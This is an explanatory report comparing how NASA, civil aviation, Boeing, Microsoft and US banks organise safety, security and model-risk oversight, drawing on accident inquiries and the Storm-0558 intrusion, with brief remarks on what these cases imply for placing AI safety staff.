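The Board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority, a body of engineers who would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only people who could waive them. They would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse trends and hazards, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, according to Graham Warwick at FlightGlobal. The shuttle flew with 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and NASA had left more than a third of these waivers unreviewed for ten years.

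The Board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office get its own budget and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff, much as the Rogers Commission had intended.

One of its models was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers who own the technical requirements there are responsible for safety, rather than a separate oversight office. This keeps safety inside engineering, as Kohli wanted, but the engineers do not report to the people who have to meet the deadline.

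After hearing that the Board would recommend a new safety body, NASA hastily began building an engineering and safety centre to re-examine recurring anomalies. When the report came out, NASA discovered that the centre was not the independent authority the Board had in mind. It was still working on a separate authority when Vaughan wrote her account in 2005. She found that the proposal was controversial inside the agency because it clashed with many people's ideas about who should be accountable.

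Later judgements were mixed. According to BTW Media, the task group that reviewed NASA's preparations found that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam, so NASA stopped launches again for a redesign. The shuttle flew 22 times between the Columbia accident and its retirement in 2011 without losing another crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, so even with no improvement in safety, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

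### Deviance that became normal

Vaughan doubts that a separate office would have been enough. Her 1996 book on Challenger popularised the phrase "normalization of deviance". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the phrase describes how departures from norms become ingrained in an organisation.

At NASA the process began with problems the shuttle's designers had not expected, when hot gas damaged the O-rings and foam hit the vehicle. When the shuttle came back safely, engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the design could tolerate it. That decision set a precedent. The next case looked familiar, and slightly worse damage widened the range they considered normal. Flights without damage in between suggested that small fixes had worked. Each decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it, and they broke few rules.

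Many independent checkers would have failed too. Vaughan argues that nobody hid the O-ring or foam problems, which were well known throughout the agency. Senior reviewers repeatedly approved flights because they relied on the project engineers' own analysis, a condition she calls "structural secrecy". NASA's outside safety panel was more independent than its internal safety staff, but it visited infrequently and did not hear about problems that the engineers had already classed as minor. She also blames the pressure to launch on schedule, which came partly from the White House and Congress and which no safety office could remove.

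The Columbia Board adopted much of this account, but that is weak confirmation, because Vaughan worked on its staff and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The best evidence for her view is that safety staff were absent from the decisions in 1986 and present in 2003, and a shuttle was lost both times. But the staff in 2003 still depended on the programme, so their silence fits the Board's explanation equally well. Vaughan also counts that dependence among the causes. She mainly disputes that reorganisation can fix the problem while the budget and launch schedule stay the same.

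Her account also complicates the claim that NASA failed because it treated safety as quality control. Erosion and foam strikes both violated the original specification, so a strict quality inspector with the power to reject the hardware would have objected to the first case of each. NASA's managers and engineers gradually stopped treating the specification as binding.

### The bias in accident reports

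Both inquiries were set up because of a disaster, so their reports cannot show how often a combined safety and quality office catches a problem in time. Between the two accidents, the shuttle flew 87 missions without losing a crew, under much the same funding arrangement that the Columbia Board condemned. Vaughan makes a similar point about the 1986 reforms, since the mistakes they prevented caused no accidents to investigate. Civil aviation's outside investigators study near misses as well as crashes, which gives them a less skewed sample.

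Reviewers were less critical of NASA in quieter years. In 1996, GAO's *Space Shuttle* concluded from interviews and a survey that the programme's culture encouraged people to discuss safety. The same year, the agency's outside safety panel decided that streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. A team that NASA appointed in 1999, after several close calls, believed that conditions had worsened since then, and it may have been right. The 1996 reviewers may also have missed the problem, because people can feel free to raise concerns for years before a manager has to choose between those concerns and a launch date.

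The Board's successful examples have the opposite bias, because it chose organisations already known for avoiding accidents. One was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The Board credited this checking with a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Commercial operators may fly different rockets or accept more risk to save money, so the figures don't show how much of the difference came from the checkers' independence.

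## Safety in aviation

Civil aviation has some safety specialists inside the companies and others permanently outside them. Airlines must run their own safety programmes, and the big American aircraft makers must have theirs working by May 2027. An outside regulator can ground aircraft, a power that no outside regulator had over the space shuttle. A separate agency investigates accidents, and pilots can report mistakes in confidence to people who have no power over their licences.

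### Inside the company

A company's own programme is a safety management system (SMS), a set of procedures for finding hazards and dealing with them before they cause an accident. The current American rule is the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the industry. It gives the example of an airline whose pilots notice that landings at one airport have suddenly become harder. With a few details filled in, the airline would go through five steps:

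1. Senior managers set a safety policy before anything goes wrong. It includes a code of ethics, and employees get a confidential way to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Otherwise the pilots might keep their difficulties to themselves.
2. Managers identify the hazard. One report could mean that a pilot had a bad day, but several about the same airport suggest a real problem. The rule defines a hazard as a condition or object that could "foreseeably" cause or contribute to an incident or accident.
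3. They assess the risk and control it. They might allow only experienced crews to land there, and they must also tell the airport, which is better placed to fix the cause.
4. They monitor whether the control works. If the reports keep coming, they go back to the third step.
5. They train the crews in the new procedure and tell them why it changed.

The rule itself counts four components, because it puts the second and third steps under one heading.

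A safety management system (SMS) can identify a difficult airport as a hazard even when the aircraft, runway and pilots all meet their requirements, so it is closer to risk management than to quality control. The FAA wants companies to do this work themselves because they are closest to the hazards and know the most about their own operations.

The FAA had little direct evidence that safety management systems (SMS) prevent accidents. It reviewed 248 accidents that charter, commuter and air-tour operators had between 2015 and 2019, and judged that an SMS could have mitigated 39 of those that killed or seriously injured people. It made this judgement in hindsight, while proposing the rule. It described its evidence from companies that had adopted an SMS voluntarily as anecdotal. It estimated that the new requirements would cost $47.4 million a year and did not quantify the benefits. American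 airlines have been required to have an SMS only since a 2015 rule, when flying was already very safe, so these systems cannot explain most of aviation's improvement.

The international standard is Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. It covers airlines, maintenance firms, aircraft designers and manufacturers, air traffic services and airports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the annex, also expects each government to run a national safety programme alongside the companies' systems. According to the FAA's *International Collaboration*, an amendment due to apply from November 2026 adds heliports and companies that fly remotely piloted aircraft internationally.

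The United States was slower to include manufacturers. Congress ordered the FAA to include them in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the 2024 rule applies to companies that hold both the design and production certificates for an aircraft. These companies had to submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and must have the system in place by 28 May 2027, according to slides on the website of the European regulator EASA. The FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025) gives charter and air-tour operators the same final deadline. Airlines had until 28 May 2025 to update their existing systems. Companies that make only parts may take part voluntarily.

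A charter operator signs a declaration that its safety management system complies with FAA rules. FAA inspectors check the system only after it is in use, during routine surveillance. A pilot who runs a charter business alone can skip most of the requirements on internal communication because the business has no other staff.

### Outside the company

The FAA approves an aircraft's design, then the factory's production system, and finally each aeroplane. It can also ground aircraft already in service. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that model until airlines had inspected the panels.

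A different agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigated the accident. Congress had set up the NTSB in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, so investigators could end up blaming another part of their own department. Congress took the NTSB out of the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that the board might have to criticise other government agencies and could do its job properly only if it was entirely separate from them.

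The tradeoff for this independence is that the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA may decline them. In 2011 the NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to train crews in communicating through their oxygen masks. The FAA issued advice instead, and in 2018 the NTSB recorded the response as unacceptable. The pilots of the Alaska Airlines flight later had trouble communicating with their masks. When they took the masks off, the mask microphones stayed on and filled their headsets with noise, so they could hear neither each other nor air traffic control and had to put the masks back on. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) notes the FAA's earlier refusal and asks the FAA only to encourage airlines to provide the training.

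Accident investigators usually arrive after the damage is done, so confidential reporting is meant to catch mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

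Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of such near misses on the FAA's behalf, removed the names and published the lessons. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences, but NASA had no power over them. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly to NASA.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

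The FAA does not have enough people to check everything itself. In 2023 it had 23 safety inspectors and 11 engineers responsible for overseeing Boeing, and only five of the inspectors worked on the 737. It therefore delegates some of its decisions to Boeing employees, who can approve designs and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries, but while they do this work they are legally treated as separate from the company and must act independently of it.

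The 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The software did what Boeing had designed it to do, so an inspector who compared the finished aircraft with the drawings would have had little reason to reject it. Someone needed to object to the design itself, and Boeing employees did part of the FAA's assessment of it. According to Fortune (2024), critics in Congress said managers had put undue pressure on these employees to approve work.

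Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and its arrangements for delegated work. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducted over 250 interviews. Its February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, describes a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Employees doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them from retaliation. Boeing's written procedures followed the international framework for a safety management system, but they were complex and kept changing, and some employees did not understand their part in them.

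Boeing had already tried to make the delegated staff more independent. In 2021 it moved the administration of their unit away from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave them an ombudsperson. The panel thought the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference but still allowed retaliation through salary decisions and furlough rankings. An employee who delays an expensive aircraft by refusing to approve its design may later be ranked low. NASA's reforms after Challenger had left a similar gap.

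The panel judged the system from documents, surveys and interviews, so it could not say how many unsafe decisions the pressure had caused. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each aircraft, on its behalf for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, which let the FAA compare its own inspectors' results with Boeing's. According to the FAA (2026), the two produced comparable findings on production quality, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the task to Boeing in full.

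This comparison is better evidence than an organisation chart, since both groups were certifying aircraft from the same production lines. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching the results and that its own privileges depended on them. The comparison also covered only the last stage of production, so it offers little reassurance about the approval of new designs, which is where the 737 MAX went wrong.

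### Four missing bolts

The panel that blew out in January 2024 was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Unlike the 737 MAX crashes, the blowout was a failure of ordinary quality control, because the aircraft did not match its approved design.

In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed four bolts and opened the plug to reach some rivets that needed repair. Boeing's procedure required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody created one. Other workers closed the plug without the bolts, and no quality inspector checked it. Over the following flights it moved upwards by fractions of an inch, until it came out at about 14,800 feet. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and nobody suffered more than minor injuries.

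Boeing's inspectors did not know there was anything to inspect, so they neither overlooked a visible fault nor gave in to a manager who wanted the aircraft delivered. The company's guidance on defects that leave the factory also assumed there would be a faulty part to examine, but in this case the parts were missing.

The NTSB put most of the blame on Boeing's training, guidance and oversight. The instructions for removing parts ran to more than 50 pages and had more exceptions than directions about when a record was necessary. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years, and between 2020 and 2023 it sent employees 12 alerts about them, mostly reminders of the paperwork. A vice-president told the NTSB that each attempt to clarify the instructions had made them more complicated. In the decade before the investigation, the share of 737 employees with more than ten years' experience also fell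 from about half to between 25% and 30%. Boeing had not formally assessed the risk of losing so much experience.

An SMS should detect this kind of hazard, and Boeing's had partly done so. In June 2023, three months before the workers opened the plug, the company began a safety assessment of part removals because problems kept recurring, but it had not finished the assessment when the plug blew out. The NTSB called the system immature. None of the 15 production workers, quality staff, contractors and front-line managers interviewed about safety culture could explain what an SMS was, and most took "safety culture" to mean avoiding injuries at work.

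Boeing had plenty of time to develop a safety management system (SMS). In 2009 it told the FAA that it expected a formal SMS to bring little benefit to its own safety and compliance, and that it would prefer companies to adopt such systems voluntarily. In 2015 it promised to introduce one as part of a settlement over alleged quality and certification lapses. The system started running in June 2021 and had still not fully reached the 737 production line in January 2024.

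The FAA also missed the warning signs. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, but none referred to the instructions for removing parts. Yet the FAA and Boeing had dealt with 16 compliance cases involving those instructions since 2018. The software for planning audits could not reliably link repeated failures of the same procedure, and the FAA normally destroyed enforcement records after five years. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA, according to CBS News. In 2026 senators introduced the *FAA SMS Compliance Review Act of 2026*, under which independent experts would review the FAA's safety management.

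The NTSB reached a more cautious conclusion about pressure than the expert panel. Most of the production workers who mentioned pressure did not consider it undue, and none said managers had made them do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisals. The NTSB planned a wider survey but abandoned it after a seven-week strike, and decided it could not assess whether pressure had contributed to the accident. More independent inspectors would probably not have prevented the accident unless they also had a better way of learning what needed inspecting.

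Since the accident, Boeing has simplified the instructions, improved training and added inspections at important stages of production. An aircraft on the 737 line may now move to the next position only if workers have finished certain jobs, or if the company has assessed the risk of moving it and planned how to reduce that risk. This gives the safety system some power to stop production, though Boeing itself decides whether the plan is good enough.

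### Barak's comparison with AI

Despite Boeing's failures, flying is extremely safe. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. This matches an estimate by the Dutch consultancy To70 for large passenger aircraft in 2017, an exceptionally safe year. The airlines' trade association, IATA, which counts more kinds of aircraft, recorded one fatal accident in about 37 million flights in 2023 and seven in 40.6 million in 2024, or roughly one in ten million over the two years. Barak's number therefore makes a typical year look a little safer than it is, but the difference does not affect his argument.

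Barak is more interested in the fifty years aviation took to cut its death rate a hundredfold, or by half about every seven and a half years. In January 2025 he expected AI to reach human-level technical ability within two to four years. At aviation's average pace, four years would reduce the death rate by less than a third. He compares AI's progress to going from bicycles to spaceships in a decade, which would also leave little time to learn from one kind of vehicle before the next replaced it.

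Barak's other reason is that AI has no single outcome to measure. An airline can count the flights that land safely, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in as many ways as people can misuse or misapply intelligence. His examples include direct physical harm, misinformation and social upheaval from changes that come too fast. Some of these harms would be hard to trace to a particular system, let alone express as a rate per million uses.

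A safe landing is an incomplete measure of safety even in aviation, so the contrast is a little too sharp. The Alaska Airlines flight landed safely with a hole in its side. If the industry had counted only fatal accidents, it would have learned nothing from the missing bolts, just as it had no way of learning from the United crew's near miss in 1974. Investigators could agree that losing a door plug was a safety failure, but people often disagree about whether an AI system's answer was harmful, so a reporting scheme for AI would first need a definition of an incident.

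A company that hosts its own AI model can replace it for every user within a day, whereas airlines needed more than three weeks to inspect nearly all of the grounded 737s. But the company still has to know what to fix. The NTSB reported within about a month that the bolts were missing, but it took almost a year and a half to publish its full explanation of why, which is longer than AI developers take to release a new model.

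## Security at Microsoft

Software companies have to deal with people who deliberately look for weaknesses in their products, which bakers and aircraft makers mostly do not. Microsoft has organised its defence in several ways since 2002. It gave a central group the job of making its products secure, moved that group into an engineering division in 2014, and set up a new security organisation in 2021. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's servers. There is only thin evidence that the 2014 move was to blame.

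### Gates's memo

By early 2002, worms that spread by themselves between Windows computers had embarrassed Microsoft. Government agencies and financial companies were among the customers complaining, according to Threatpost. On 15 January, co-founder Bill Gates emailed every full-time employee about "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when Microsoft had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security".

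The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the whole memo and mocked part of it. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as an example of good practice, and the newspaper replied that Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation.

After Gates's memo, Microsoft ordered more than 11,000 Windows engineers to stop all development while the company spent ten weeks on security. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005), who both worked on security at Microsoft, wrote that these "security pushes" would have been much harder without active support from top management. The pushes also squeezed a lot of work that belonged earlier in a product's development into a few weeks, so in 2004 Microsoft adopted a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

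### The Security Development Lifecycle

Suppose a team is writing a new email program. Under the SDL it would go through six stages:

1. **Requirements.** The team asks the central security group for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. Together they settle what the program must protect and which checks it has to pass.
2. **Design.** The team draws up a threat model. It lists what an attacker might want, such as the user's files, and every route to it, such as attachments and links. An attachment that runs code could let a stranger delete the files, so the team decides to block attachments of that kind. It also switches off features that few people use, since each one gives attackers another way in.
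3. **Implementation.** Programmers follow rules for writing safe code, and automated tools scan their work for common mistakes. Testers feed the program malformed messages to see whether it breaks, which is called fuzzing. Trained developers also read the code, because the tools miss some errors.
4. **Verification.** While outside users try an early version, the team holds a security push and goes through the code again, including old code from previous versions.
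5. **Release.** Two to six months before the program is finished, the central group carries out a Final Security Review. It questions the team, rechecks bugs that the team had decided were harmless and, for a major product, tries to break in.
6. **Support.** Outsiders will still find flaws after release. The team fixes them, works out how they got through, and changes its tools or code reviews accordingly.

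The process covered almost every product, with exceptions such as games for very young children. Product teams did most of the work, and Microsoft deliberately kept the central group small so that responsibility would stay with those teams.

It is less clear how much power the central group had over a release. No covered product could ship without the final review, but Lipner and Howard say the review showed the product team and top management how well the software would withstand attack and was not simply a pass-or-fail test. Managers evidently paid attention, since the first such review significantly affected the default settings of Windows Server 2003. Howard told eWeek that the process was "absolutely mandatory" and that the order came from Gates and Steve Ballmer, the chief executive.

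Lipner and Howard viewed late testing much as Deming viewed factory inspection. They wrote that penetration testing, in which friendly experts attack the product, "is not the way to achieve security". If those experts find many flaws just before release, the earlier stages have failed, and the team should go back to them instead of patching only the flaws the experts found.

### Did it work?

In 2004 Microsoft published counts of the security bulletins it had issued for three products. A bulletin tells customers about one or more flaws.

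| Product | Before the new process | After it | Period compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 (serious bulletins only) | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on the market |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after a major update |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after a major update |

The drop for Windows is too large to be luck. The drop for Exchange might be luck, since a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in fourteen even if the risk hadn't changed. For SQL Server and Exchange, Microsoft also compared the same product at two ages. People tend to find the easy flaws first, so the numbers for those products might have fallen anyway.

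Later figures suggest the same. Neowin's *Windows Vista One Year Vulnerability Report* repeats Microsoft's count of 36 vulnerabilities fixed in Vista's first year, compared with 65 for Windows XP. Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft, and all such counts depend on how hard outsiders look for flaws. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* cites more independent evidence from an outside researcher, whose tests found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and seven potential ones in Office 2010.

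Some security specialists were still unimpressed in 2011, and one complained on a mailing list that the types of flaw in Microsoft's products had hardly changed. Christey (2011) replied that this impression came partly from Microsoft's vague advisories, which used labels like "memory corruption" that made different flaws look the same. The process probably made Microsoft's software safer, though nobody can say by how much.

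### The 2014 reorganisation

On 18 September 2014 Microsoft laid off about 2,100 people, including some from the Trustworthy Computing group, which ran the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) reported that the company had "effectively shut down" the group and would split the remaining staff between its cloud and legal departments. A Threatpost article suggested that the group's experts might work more closely with the engineers or leave.

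Scott Charney, who ran Trustworthy Computing, disagreed that the group was closing. In Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014), he wrote that he had designed the changes himself. He argued that the old procedures suited boxed software released every three years but were not enough for online services that engineers update continually and test on live users. Every part of the company had also taken up security by then. Trustworthy Computing would move into the Cloud and Enterprise division under his leadership and keep company-wide responsibility for the SDL and a related programme for running online services securely.

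Charney had an obvious reason to present the layoffs favorably, but the group survived the month. Microsoft was still publishing posts under his Trustworthy Computing title in December 2015, so "dissolved" is too strong a word for what happened in 2014. The group lost staff, and it lost some independence because it now belonged to a division whose products it was supposed to check. Marshall's quality staff at NASA had been in a similar position.

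Microsoft also had a chief information security officer (CISO) throughout. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Bret Arsenault held the post from October 2009 until December 2023. A CISO mainly protects a company's own computers and data, whereas Trustworthy Computing worked on the products customers bought. Cloud services blurred that distinction, since customers' email was now stored on Microsoft's own computers.

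Charlie Bell joined Microsoft from Amazon in September 2021 to head its security division, according to CRN's *Microsoft Hires Ex-Google Cloud President Hayete Gallot As New Security Chief*. *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* (Uren, 2026) describes the division as a new organisation. It cites a 2022 press profile in which long-serving managers resisted Bell's proposals for dealing with vulnerabilities faster, thinking he was setting too high a standard.

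### A key from 2016

When someone signs in to an online mail service, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, which works like a visitor's pass. The mail server accepts the token instead of asking for the password again. The identity system signs each token with a secret key to prevent forgeries. Anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens for any accounts the key covers, without their passwords.

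In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began using a stolen key to read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes several failures that made this possible.

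Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Engineers replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. After this caused a large outage in 2021, they stopped replacing the keys altogether. Microsoft had no system to warn anyone that a key was getting old.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that told them apart, so the business mail servers accepted a consumer key.

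The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. Its security staff spotted unusual activity in its mail systems on 15 June, and the next day a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

### The review board's findings

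The Cyber Safety Review Board brought together government officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents. The Department of Homeland Security published the board's report on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

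The Board based this partly on a comparison with other cloud companies, which had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for instance, records the tokens it issues in a database wherever it can, so a forged token has no matching record. The Board also objected to how Microsoft had explained the theft. In September 2023 the company published a probable cause. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation, but corrected it only the following March, after repeated questions from the Board. In the meantime, Microsoft had disclosed a separate break-in by Russian state hackers.

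The Board quoted Gates's memo and said the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a plan for reform with dates, and suggested that they consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved. Like the NTSB in aviation, it could only make recommendations. Uren reports that the Trump administration has since disbanded the Board.

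### Was the reorganisation to blame?

The intrusion came almost nine years after the reorganisation, but one of its causes was much older. Microsoft designed its consumer identity system more than 20 years ago, with no automatic way to replace keys. In 2009 and 2011, hackers whom the industry links to Storm-0558 attacked the identity systems of other technology companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that every other major cloud company had worked on this weakness in its own systems, but Microsoft had not given it enough priority. For the first few years after those attacks, Trustworthy Computing still had its full staff and separate position.

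In 2021, more than six years after the reorganisation, Microsoft decided to stop replacing keys. Bell's new organisation then had about 20 months to find the old key before the hackers used it. None of the Board's seven reasons for its verdict on Microsoft's culture concerns the 2014 changes.

The threat had also changed. The SDL's main checkpoint comes before a release, but a key ages without one, so even a strong central reviewer could have missed an old key. Charney was right that procedures designed for boxed software were not enough, but his group had kept charge of a programme for running services, so the problem was within someone's remit. The servers also failed to distinguish between the two kinds of key, a more traditional software flaw that good threat modelling might have caught.

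The reorganisation may still be partly to blame. Microsoft may have laid off people who would have insisted on replacing the keys, and a group outside the cloud division might have found it easier to insist. Testing this speculation would require knowing who argued for what inside Microsoft in 2021, and whether Google and Amazon kept their security specialists separate. Microsoft's case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's decision to dissolve its specialist safety teams will lead to disaster.

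The evidence better supports Uren's explanation that even an exceptional manager can't change much if the chief executive isn't interested. Microsoft neglected its identity system both when it had a separate security group and when it didn't. Its biggest security efforts came in 2002 and 2024, when its leaders made security the priority under heavy outside pressure.

### The Secure Future Initiative

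Microsoft (2023) announced the Secure Future Initiative on 2 November 2023, before the review board had reported, and expanded it a month after the report came out. In *Security above all else* (2024), Microsoft put security ahead of all other features and said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security milestones. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between it and another priority, nearly the same instruction Gates had given 22 years earlier.

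The new structure is meant to keep security officers close to the engineers but independent of them. GeekWire reported that by September 2024 Microsoft had 13 deputy CISOs in its product groups, all reporting directly to the central CISO's office. The Rogers Commission had wanted a similar arrangement for NASA's safety staff. According to CIO Dive, senior leaders were to review progress every week and discuss it with the board every quarter. Microsoft says the deputies oversee risk, defence and compliance alongside product leaders, which doesn't sound like the power to veto releases.

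Tying executives' pay to security gives them a reason to care about it, provided the milestones measure the right things. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they do, as Microsoft's latest progress report shows. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) adds that phishing-resistant sign-in checks now cover 99.97% of user and device combinations, and that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused apps.

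Microsoft chose and measured these numbers itself. They measure work done, not whether attackers now succeed less often. Stronger sign-in checks would not have stopped Storm-0558 from forging tokens, because a forged token skips the sign-in. Microsoft (2024) made a more relevant promise in a table responding to the review board, which was to protect every identity token with validation that could expose a forgery.

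Uren thinks the effort is already fading. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) announced that Hayete Gallot, from Google Cloud, would replace Bell as head of security. Uren objected that the message was about selling security products and contained nothing on the importance of security itself. Much of the message is about sales, but Nadella also called security a core priority and the work "mission critical", so Uren overstates his case.

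The changes since then can also be read either way. In July, PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s New Security Chief Replaces Top Execs to Force an AI Overhaul* (2026) reported that Gallot was consolidating engineering teams and developing more AI security products. Geller's *Accountability, oversight and AI* (2026) reported that by September the company's leaders were saying the wider overhaul was producing results.

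### A profession that survived

Microsoft now calls security a core responsibility of every employee, and more than 99% of full-time staff have completed the compulsory training. In its first ten months or so, the Secure Future Initiative used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. Many of them were presumably ordinary engineers doing security work temporarily. Yet the company has more senior security posts than before the intrusion.

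Other companies divide security work similarly. Programmers and office staff learn basic precautions, while specialists with their own qualifications test systems, investigate break-ins and advise management. *The CISO's evolving role* (Borkar, 2026), a Microsoft article, still describes the chief information security officer (CISO) as a distinct executive, and adds protecting the company's use of AI to the job. This combination of general training and specialist staff is one reason people propose cybersecurity as a model for where to place AI safety staff.

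Security specialists are still needed partly because their opponents learn. A hacker who finds one route closed will look for another, whereas a worn die in a factory doesn't adapt to inspection. Lipner and Howard gave this as the reason for training engineers every year, since even a fully competent engineer would fall behind as attacks changed.

AI is now taking over some of the search for security flaws. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, settings and network together for small weaknesses that an attacker could combine. The company's security engineers check the agents' findings and have confirmed more than 90% of them.

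## Model risk in banks

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold and which payments look fraudulent. A bad model can lose money even when every employee follows the rules, so banks check that their models are sound and that staff use them properly. This practice is called model risk management, and American regulators have had to decide whether AI fits into it. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners not to treat AI as a "separate and distinct risk category". This is the plainest statement any official body has made of the case for merging AI safety into ordinary risk management.

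### Effective challenge

On 4 April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on model risk, known to bankers by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This includes a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default but not a spreadsheet that adds up last month's loans.

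The main principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the bank to change it. The agencies thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator, who checks the model, has a stronger incentive to find faults if her pay doesn't depend on its launch. She also needs to know enough statistics to find them and have enough standing for the bank to act on them. NASA's safety representatives attended the discussions of the space shuttle Columbia's damaged wing, but had neither the means to analyse the damage nor the standing to insist on more pictures.

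Large banks typically put their validators in the second of the three lines, under a chief risk officer instead of the head of lending. The 2011 guidance also called for giving the staff who control model risk the authority to restrict a model's use. This authority is closer to a veto than any power Microsoft's security advisers are known to have had.

### A credit-scoring model, from design to audit

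Suppose a bank wants to offer its existing customers loans of up to $10,000 and needs a model to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years. The stages below follow the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 but kept its main steps.

The developers first write down the model's purpose. They fit it to the bank's past loans, then test it on loans they held back and on loans from a later year. They test it on later loans because a model can fit the patterns of one period too closely. Loan officers comment on the results, since they may know why a group of borrowers looks safer on paper than it is.

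The validators then examine the design. They notice that the data covers only people to whom the bank actually lent, so the model has learned nothing directly about the applicants it turned away. They also compare predictions with outcomes. Among 2,000 borrowers to whom the model gave a 3% chance of default, it predicted 60 defaults, but the records show 84. The typical chance variation, by the same reasoning as on a factory's control chart, is:

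√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6 defaults

The result is just over three standard errors too high, enough for Shewhart to have looked for a cause. But borrowers are less independent of one another than parts on a production line. If a large local employer closes, many of them default together, so the 24 extra defaults might come from one bad year in one town. The validators check where and when the defaults happened before deciding whether to have the model rebuilt or to limit its use.

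Banks normally validate a model before its first use. The 2026 guidance allows exceptions, for reasons such as an urgent business need, if the bank compensates with limits or closer monitoring.

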